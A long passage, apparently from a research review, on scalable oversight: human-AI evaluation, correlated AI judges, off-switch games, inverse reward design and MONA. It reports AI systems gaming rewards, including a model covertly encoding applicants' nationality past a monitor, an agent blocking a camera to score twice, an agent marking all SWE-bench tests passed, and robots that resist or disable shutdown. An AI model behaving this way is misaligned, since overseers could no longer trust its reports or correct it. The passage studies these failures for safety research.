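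The same method brought no improvement on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's sub-questions covered what a conversation was about, but not whether one of the speakers was deceiving the other. An assistant that divides up a task therefore influences the verdict through the sub-questions it chooses, even if people answer all of them.

### Dividing cases by confidence

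People and AI raters can also work separately. An AI rater judges every case and reports its confidence, people judge the cases where that confidence is below some threshold, and the final ratings combine the two. This works if people are better than the AI on the cases they receive, even if they are worse overall.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Their AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and decided whether the sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence score.

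The AI was right 87.7% of the time, while individual people averaged 75.1% and a majority vote among several people reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's answers for those sentences, about 15% of the set, raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold that did best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

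Xu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on a wider range of tasks. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, the human majority 49.9%, and the combination 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect division of the questions between them could have added no more than 8.9 points. The actual gain was 0.4 points because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants came from an online research site and many of the questions were at graduate level, so specialists might have added more. But specialists could help only with the questions passed to them, which would not include those the model got wrong with high confidence.

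### What the evaluator gets to see

Jain and colleagues then let people use the AI fact-checker as an assistant on the sentences where it was least confident. Some groups saw only its search results and selected quotations, while others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence.

When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, even if they also saw the confidence score and even though everyone had been warned that the AI could be wrong. This is over-reliance, in which people trust an assistant so much that they adopt its mistakes. The losses offset the gains, so the fuller display did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

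Showing only search results and quotations worked better. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% instead of 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A quotation from a reliable page can still be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. With this evidence, the divided method reached 91.3% accuracy overall. A one-round debate, in which one assistant argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, neither helped nor harmed people's accuracy.

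The benefit did not last once people had more practice. Working alone, they then reached 82.7% on the full set of sentences. By then, showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A display that helps new evaluators may therefore hinder them a few months later.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and questioned how much of this success came from real checking. On factual questions, people who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and accuracy was highest when they had sent none.

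Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't. Suppose a person faces 100 questions with four options each, knows the answers to 40, and would guess on the other 60, getting 15 of those right. Alone, they would score 55. If the model is right 70% of the time on both groups of questions, the person can answer the 40 themselves and copy the model on the rest, and score 40 + 42 = 82. That is higher than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't examined any of the model's arguments. This stops working as supervision once the model knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis can't prove that people did this, because harder questions also lead to longer conversations and because a second task, about long stories, showed no such pattern.

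Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In a preliminary one, people who talked to a language model were right 69% of the time, and people who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time. In the main experiment, 106 participants each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research. This group scored 73% and the group without guidance scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. Neither group beat GPT-4 alone, which scored 75%.

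Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many took the lack of contradicting evidence as support. One participant wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Experts who reviewed GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert find the error.

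The two sets of results conflict less than they might seem to. Jain and colleagues got their best results when people saw evidence without a verdict, whereas everyone in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues saw the verdict before doing any research. The tasks also differed. A quotation is often enough to show whether a sentence is accurate, but a non-lawyer who finds the right legal rule may still not know how to apply it. Neither experiment alone shows how much of the difference in results comes from the order of information and how much from the difficulty of the subject.

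Critiques can influence people in the same way as verdicts. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four reviewers read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people, the closer agreement could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if the critique had brought the ratings closer together. Anyone who treated the agreement as four separate opinions would be overconfident.

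### AI raters and written principles

AI raters can also replace people in the comparisons that train a model. People write principles, and an AI rater chooses whichever of two answers fits those principles better. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, it shows that written principles can partly substitute for continuous human judgement. Writing the principles requires far less reading than comparing every pair of answers.

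A written principle is also a stated goal, and an AI rater may apply it too literally. Suppose the principle is to prefer the answer that gives less help to criminals. A literal rater would favour refusing to tell a novelist how burglars choose a house. The model in training would then learn to refuse such questions, even though no person had judged refusal the better answer.

Raters can also apply the same instructions differently. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* reports a test in which three AI models checked the same 300 solutions for shortcuts. Gemini flagged 26.4% of them and Claude 25.8%, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, apparently because it interpreted rules meant to narrow the definition as allowing it to flag more. A developer who used only GPT-5.2 would have applied a different standard from the written one.

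A rater also needs access to the relevant facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that AI judges miss faults when the evidence lies outside what they can see. If another system automatically makes repairs based on the judge's reports, it can introduce new faults, and the result can be worse than doing nothing. The paper recommends checking each repair with something outside both systems. A person, a test or a measurement can provide that check.

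### When the person and the assistant miss the same things

How much a second evaluator adds depends on which errors both evaluators miss. Suppose there are 100 flawed outputs, of which a person working alone would miss 40 and an assistant would miss 30. If their mistakes are independent, the person misses 40% of the 30 that got past the assistant, which leaves

100 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 12

flawed outputs undetected. If the person also misses everything the assistant misses, 30 remain. That is no better than using the assistant alone, although the person did catch 60 of the 100 flaws.

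For cases in between, let p and q be the shares that the person and the assistant miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

pq + ρ √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) )

If a person misses 40 of 100 flawed outputs (p = 0.4) and the assistant misses 30 (q = 0.3), a correlation of 0.4 between their misses leaves about 21 flawed outputs undetected by both. The correlation can be at most about 0.8, which happens when the person also misses all 30 outputs that the assistant misses.

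This calculation assumes that the person accepts every correct warning from the assistant. In the independent case, the assistant catches 28 flaws that the person would have missed. If the person wrongly dismisses a quarter of those warnings, another 7 flaws get through, for a total of 19. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, such as CriticGPT's invented bugs, which take up time and give people a reason to distrust the correct warnings.

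A person and an assistant may share blind spots before they start working together. Both may find a confident tone convincing, or know too little about a subject. Over-reliance can also create shared blind spots. If the person in the example stops searching whenever the assistant reports nothing, the 18 flaws that only the person would have caught go undetected. The number of undetected flaws rises from 12 to 30, even though the two made independent mistakes when they worked separately.

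Replacing the person with more AI raters often does little to solve this problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries whose votes all came from the same model. The correlation between errors was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models on one test. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model, and debates among the models did worse than the strongest model taking part.

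*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar overlap when AI judges applied written marking schemes. In 83 cases where a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which would also make the judges seem to err together. Even so, as with ensembles of reward models, looking for disagreement between the judges would not have revealed the errors they shared.

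Evidence is mixed on how much it helps to choose judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and that more accurate models did too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The studies used different tasks and measures, but both give reason to doubt that agreement among several AI judges is as strong evidence as agreement among several independent judges.

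### When a person's judgement still makes a difference

Joint evaluation extends human judgement when the person can check what the assistant offers and still catches some of the errors the assistant misses. The /safedir example meets the first condition because a programmer can try the path and see the result. It meets the second only if the programmer also looks for bugs the assistant didn't mention. If people accept the assistant's verdict because they can't assess its reasons, the assistant's judgement has replaced theirs, even if they formally make the decision.

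Higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether people are catching an AI system's mistakes or just adopting its correct answers. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting correct answers, and they showed little ability to catch the model's mistakes. This kind of help can get more questions answered correctly, but it offers little protection when the evaluator's job is to catch the system's errors.

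Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates are better evidence of extended judgement. The debaters defended both answers, so people could not score well by deferring to a single assistant. People's accuracy improved after debate but not after consultancy, which suggests that the exchange helped them judge the answers. But the gain was modest, and both debaters were copies of one model, so a flaw that the model missed would not come up in the debate.

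A useful test is to give people outputs with known flaws that the assistant missed and count how many they catch. They would catch 18 out of 30 in the independent case above and none in the fully shared case. Developers should also count how often people reject correct warnings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between a check that lets a false claim through even when done properly and a check that the person does wrongly. If the first happens at most 20% of the time and the second at most 10%, then at most 30% of false claims get past one check and at most 2.7% get past three independent checks. But a person who misunderstands the subject may make the same mistake all three times.

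These methods have been tested more in experiments than in everyday use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. Companies may use some of these protocols without saying so. The experiments mostly use short programs, single sentences and questions with two possible answers, where researchers already know what the evaluator should find.

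## Settling what was meant before the system acts

An evaluator who rates a finished action can change what a system does next time, but can't undo what it has already done. This hardly matters in an Atari game, where a bad run does no harm and developers can go back to an earlier copy of the policy, but it matters a great deal when an assistant has deleted the only copy of a file or sent money to a stranger. Restoring an earlier version of the assistant won't recover the file or the money. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call the usual response to reward hacking "patching", in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer favours that behaviour. They thought people could probably still do this before reward hacking caused a catastrophe, but did not expect that to last, since more capable systems might hide their behaviour, spread too widely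 to patch, or actively prevent patching.

People's judgement can also come earlier. A system can treat the goal people gave it as evidence of what they want, or ask them before it acts. Developers can reward each step for how promising an overseer thinks it is, before anyone knows the result.

### The stated goal as evidence

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent treats its reward as the definition of success. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as it watches the person. It always aims to maximize the person's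 reward, and learns only what that involves. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

Older methods of inferring preferences from behaviour assumed that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Acting that way can teach the robot poorly. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began by treating all preferences as equally likely would then infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because they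 share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody wrote teaching or learning into the reward.

### Terrain that the designer never considered

A written reward can serve as evidence in the same way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and it may drive into the lava if it maximises that reward as written.

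In their model, the reward for a path ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features of the path, such as squares of grass, and w gives each feature a weight. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights that capture what she wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β w*·φ̃ )

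Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the paths a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some other set of weights w is what she wanted:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp( β w·φ̃ ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot assigned to the weights w before it saw her reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so weights don't become more probable merely because they score all paths highly.

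Alice's maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whichever reward she writes. The lava weight is multiplied by that zero and drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass and dirt from her reward, but its beliefs about lava stay unchanged.

This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot picks the path with the highest average reward. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava is worth 8 by Alice's reward and a detour is worth 6, and the robot gives equal probability to lava adding −10, 0 or 10. The shortcut is then worth −2, 8 or 18, which still averages 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot pick the path with the best worst case, so it takes the detour. They acknowledge as a limitation that it would also take the detour if the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold.

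In tests on simulated maps with lava on about 5% of the squares, a robot using the method entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot went to the lava squares, while the robot using the method went to a target that both sensors identified.

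In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still helped, but all the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The designers in these experiments were simulated, and the method assumes that their mistakes are random. It also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among those the robot considers.

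### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the goal can also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give a robot three options. It can act at once without asking the person, announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth

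0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

on average. If the person always vetoes the bad version and allows the good one, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

so the robot does best to leave its off switch alone. The paper proves that a robot never loses by waiting for a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action might be good or might be bad. The person's veto gives it information about the value of the action, which a power cut would not.

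This advantage shrinks as the person becomes less reliable. If the person makes the right decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10p + 0.4 × (−20)(1 − p) = 14p − 8

The table also includes an action the robot is more confident about, with a 0.9 probability of +10 and a 0.1 probability of −20. Acting at once is worth 7, and waiting is worth 11p − 2.

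| Person's reliability | Waiting, if 60% likely to be good | Robot's best choice | Waiting, if 90% likely to be good | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | Wait | 9.0 | Wait |
| 90% | 4.6 | Wait | 7.9 | Wait |
| 80% | 3.2 | Wait | 6.8 | Act at once |
| 60% | 0.4 | Wait | 4.6 | Act at once |
| 50% | −1.0 | Switch off | 3.5 | Act at once |

If the action is doubtful and the robot can't rely on the person, it does nothing. If it thinks the action is 90% likely to be good, it bypasses anyone who is right less than about 82% of the time. Sometimes we would want this. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot too confident in its own judgement would treat a competent adult the same way.

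People may also be more careful when more is at stake. The paper models this by assuming that the person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, the person allows the +10 action 73% of the time but the −20 action 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 3.4 for the doubtful action, even though the person wrongly vetoes the +10 action more than a quarter of the time.

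For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best choice is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

where π′ is how quickly the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The first term offsets that loss when the robot is uncertain and people's decisions depend on how good the action is.

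In the paper's simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Making a robot as uncertain as possible so that it always defers can therefore reduce its value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot too certain to accept correction and one too uncertain to be efficient.

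### When the robot is wrong about people

These results assume that the robot has an accurate model of the person. Suppose someone is right 95% of the time but the robot believes they are right only 80% of the time. It will take the action it thinks is 90% likely to be good without giving them a chance to veto it, and get 7 on average, although waiting would have been worth 8.45. The opposite error is also a problem, because a robot that overrates a careless person will treat their approval as strong evidence.

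A robot may also fail to consider something that people care about. Suppose a self-driving car assumes that passengers care only about saving time and fuel, and a passenger tells it to take a slower, longer road for the view. No balance between time and fuel makes this the best road, so the car treats the order as a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots whose models were missing relevant features obeyed less than they should, while robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more.

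They therefore recommend giving robots a richer model than seems necessary and estimating preferences by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. In their simplified setting, a robot that does this takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how reliable the person is. It also obeys the person's first order whenever some preference in its model could justify that order. If it is about to refuse a first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should be more obedient.

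Milli and colleagues prove that always following orders is best only if the person giving them never makes mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, a robot can do better by learning from many orders what the person wants and disregarding the occasional bad one. But the researchers advise designers to err on the side of obedience while models of people remain imperfect.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that learning from people's orders can't replace a working off switch. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, making the risky action worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. But one robot in ten has a programming error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. This gives 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about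 θ, even if ordered to shut down.

A faulty robot encounters the dangerous value of θ in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person can't expect a net gain whatever orders they give. The robot is uncertain about θ but not about the formula that contains it, so its uncertainty can protect people only from errors the robot treats as possible.

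Carey then adds a small piece of code that always carries out a shutdown order, whatever the robot calculates. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Programmers can check this code more easily than an entire model of human values. But it doesn't work if the faulty robot can reach its goal in a way that prevents anyone from giving the shutdown order. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down doesn't solve this, because correctly programmed robots would then shut themselves down as well.

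Carey's example doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, since it drops the theorem's assumption that the robot's beliefs are sound. But it does suggest that designers should use uncertainty to make a robot consult people, and add a separate switch to protect people when that fails.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the person and the system each see only part of the situation, the system may have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the person might veto a safe action because they lack a fact that the system has. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which a system that plays the cooperative game will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person requests shutdown only when it is needed and that the system knows what the person has observed.

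### From small games to Minecraft

Researchers long tested these ideas only in games with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to building houses in Minecraft, with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. The assistant sees the person's actions but not the design they have in mind. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

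A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network predicts the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 block changes. When AssistanceZero helped, the two completed 80%, and the person made only 158 changes. The best version of the standard algorithm saved the person only 9 changes. In a trial with real people, AssistanceZero significantly reduced how many actions they took, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. This trial makes the result more convincing, since an assistant trained with a simulated person might have misread real people.

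The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. This works in Minecraft because a misplaced block does little harm and is easy to remove. An assistant that transfers money or deletes files can't safely learn what people want by making mistakes and being corrected.

### Asking before acting

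Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions, because it usually rewards them for single replies that people rate highly. For example, suppose a model is 70% sure which of two things a user means. The user would rate a correct guess 1, a wrong guess 0, and a question 0.5, because a question doesn't yet solve their problem. Guessing would average 0.7, so training would favour it, even though asking first would lead to an answer rated 1.

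How much a question is worth depends on whether the user can reverse a mistake. Suppose a user says "delete the old reports", and the assistant is 70% sure that this means reports more than five years old. The user might instead mean reports that newer versions have replaced. A correct deletion is worth 10, and a wrong one costs 20 if there is no backup. Guessing is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

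on average, while asking is worth 10 minus the cost of the interruption. With a backup, a wrong deletion might cost only 1, so guessing is worth 6.7. If the interruption costs the equivalent of 5, the assistant should ask when there is no backup and guess when there is one.

Interruptions add up over a long task. If the assistant is 99% sure that a step is worth +10 rather than −20, a perfectly reliable veto raises the step's average value only from 9.7 to 9.9, so asking isn't worthwhile if it takes up more than 0.2 worth of the person's time. Someone who receives dozens of such requests may also begin to approve them without reading, which makes their answers less reliable. At this level of confidence, even if waiting takes no time, it is worse than acting at once unless the person is right at least 98% of the time. An assistant that saves its questions for uncertain or irreversible steps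 is likely to get more careful answers.

The assistant also has to notice that an instruction is ambiguous. If it never considers that "old" might mean "replaced", it will see no reason to ask. Showing the user a list of the files it plans to delete can catch this misreading, because the user may recognise a file that should stay. If a plan is too long to read, the user might need help from another AI system, which brings risks of over-reliance and shared blind spots.

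Inverse reward design offers one way to choose questions. Alice's robot is uncertain what lava is worth because her reward doesn't cover it, and its best route depends on that value. It could ask her about lava rather than waste a question on grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key to dealing with badly written rewards. An answer would also solve the pot of gold problem, since the robot would no longer have to avoid everything unfamiliar.

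### Approving steps before their results are known

Asking about every step of a long task would be impractical, so developers can instead use people's judgement of individual steps during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for everything that follows it. At step i, it favours the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all later steps j. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later evaluation easier to fool. Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the sum and adding an overseer's judgement:

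r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains a system using the immediate reward, r_I, and approval, r_A, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Training optimises only one step ahead, so any longer-term planning the system learns has to come from what the overseer expects to be useful. The approval can come from a person, a reward model trained on people's comparisons, or another AI system, as long as it doesn't depend on what happened after the action.

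The first experiment with MONA used a small Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it counts only the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing from making the next step easier.

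The experiment's results matched this calculation. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and programs that passed them, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They acknowledge that this probably affected how it learned.

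In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

Ordinary training taught the model to secretly pass on the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the model described the same finances in more worrying terms and then rejected the application. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead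 of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information, so the monitor's penalty wasn't necessary for the secrecy. The researchers suspect the model was already inclined not to mention nationality.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole for 1 point. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole and score twice. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. The further ahead the agent was trained to look, the more likely it was to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors they could set how far ahead it looked so that it did the task without cheating.

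### Why approval must not depend on results

An overseer might want to see how a step turns out before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by passing each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and basing approval on the copy's decision. The training was still myopic, but the model again learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, because the fixed copy responded to the hints and the approval therefore rewarded them.

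An overseer can judge a proposed step in several ways, some safer than others. The safest is for the overseer to work out how they would finish the task themselves, and approve the step only if it would help them do so. This excludes any plan they couldn't carry out. A less restrictive method is to estimate how useful the step will be if the system continues, without watching what it does next. The overseer might also ask a panel of forecasters, but forecasters paid for accuracy could notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without mentioning why. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real results and adds them up, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

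MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could still write code that returns a stored answer for each expected test case, and a chatbot could still flatter its user in a single reply. Training can also reward the system for making a bad step look good to whoever approves it. So developers have to keep each step small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. MONA applies during training, so a dangerous step still needs a check before the finished system takes it.

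### What performance is lost

In the loan task, the only reward lost under MONA was what the model could have earned by using nationality, and in the programming task the true results improved. The more serious loss occurs when the overseer doesn't recognise a good plan. Suppose one step will lead to a result worth 0.6, which the overseer values correctly, and a stranger step will lead to a result worth 1, which the overseer values at only 0.3. MONA favours the first step, so the result is worth 0.4 less than it could have been. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a system trained this way to learn AlphaGo's move 37, because human experts didn't see its value at first.

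The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. The risks still seemed small enough for developers to rely on better monitoring, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Developers can also choose a compromise in which training accounts for outcomes a few steps ahead and approval covers the rest. This usually improves performance but leaves more room for cheating.

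The downside could be much larger if the approval itself comes from an imperfect model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) checked the original result using data that the MONA researchers had released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of games.

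Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, which estimated how likely each step was to lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. He ran most settings only once, for at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat. Longer training could teach it to do the task or to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

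## Human feedback alongside automatic scoring in current models

Much of the training behind current language models uses automatic scoring, in which a program, rather than a person, computes the reward for each output. The program might compare a mathematical answer with an answer key, or run unit tests, which check whether code gives the right result for particular inputs. Many papers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers usually combine it with training on preferences.

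The main attraction of automatic scoring is that it saves time. Reinforcement learning requires a huge number of attempts, and reading an attempt takes far longer than running a test on it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied programming attempts of roughly 80,000 tokens each, or about 60,000 words, which would take a person around four hours to read. Flattery and a confident tone also don't affect scores based on an answer key.

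### How a faulty test rewards a false solution

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, and an attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. In a simple version of one common training method, the further an attempt's score is above the average of the eight, the more training increases its likelihood. If four programs pass by solving the problem, a fifth passes by returning stored answers to the tests, and the other three fail, the average is 5/8. Each of the five passing programs is 1 − 5/8 = 3/8 above the average, so training reinforces the stored answers as much as the real solutions.

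Suppose one of the tests expects a wrong result, so no correct program can pass. Only the program with stored answers scores, and the average falls to 1/8. That program gets a push of 7/8, while the other seven attempts get −1/8, even if some of them are correct. Training therefore favours cheating most strongly where honest attempts cannot succeed. A sound but very difficult problem has a similar effect if the tests leave a loophole, because honest attempts rarely score.

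A weakness in the program that runs the tests can be worse than a wrong test, because it affects every problem at once. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an agent that researchers at UC Berkeley built to expose such a weakness in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for models to fix. The agent added code that marked every test as passed, and scored 100%. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design training tasks carefully because models can learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

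People still write many of the tasks and tests used in this kind of training, so a case they forget becomes a gap in the reward. They also read samples of the transcripts, which record what a model did during a task, and rate conversations. Any of these people might recognise a false solution that the scoring program accepts. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gave the example of an agent that is asked for a 3D rendering and might fake one with an image generator. A client who asked for the underlying 3D model would discover this, but a program that checked only for a picture of the right size would accept the fake.

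### How often models game their scores

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The scoring program checked only that every answer was present and correctly formatted. A model gamed this setting if it invented an answer without reporting the empty file. In another, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. Two settings used programming problems with one wrong test.

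In a customer-service setting, the model was supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers compared how often it withheld the link from friendly and rude customers. If it withheld the link from 5% of friendly customers and 30% of rude ones, for example, its gaming rate would be the difference, 25%. If it withheld the link more often from friendly customers, the rate was set to zero, so chance alone could produce a small positive rate.

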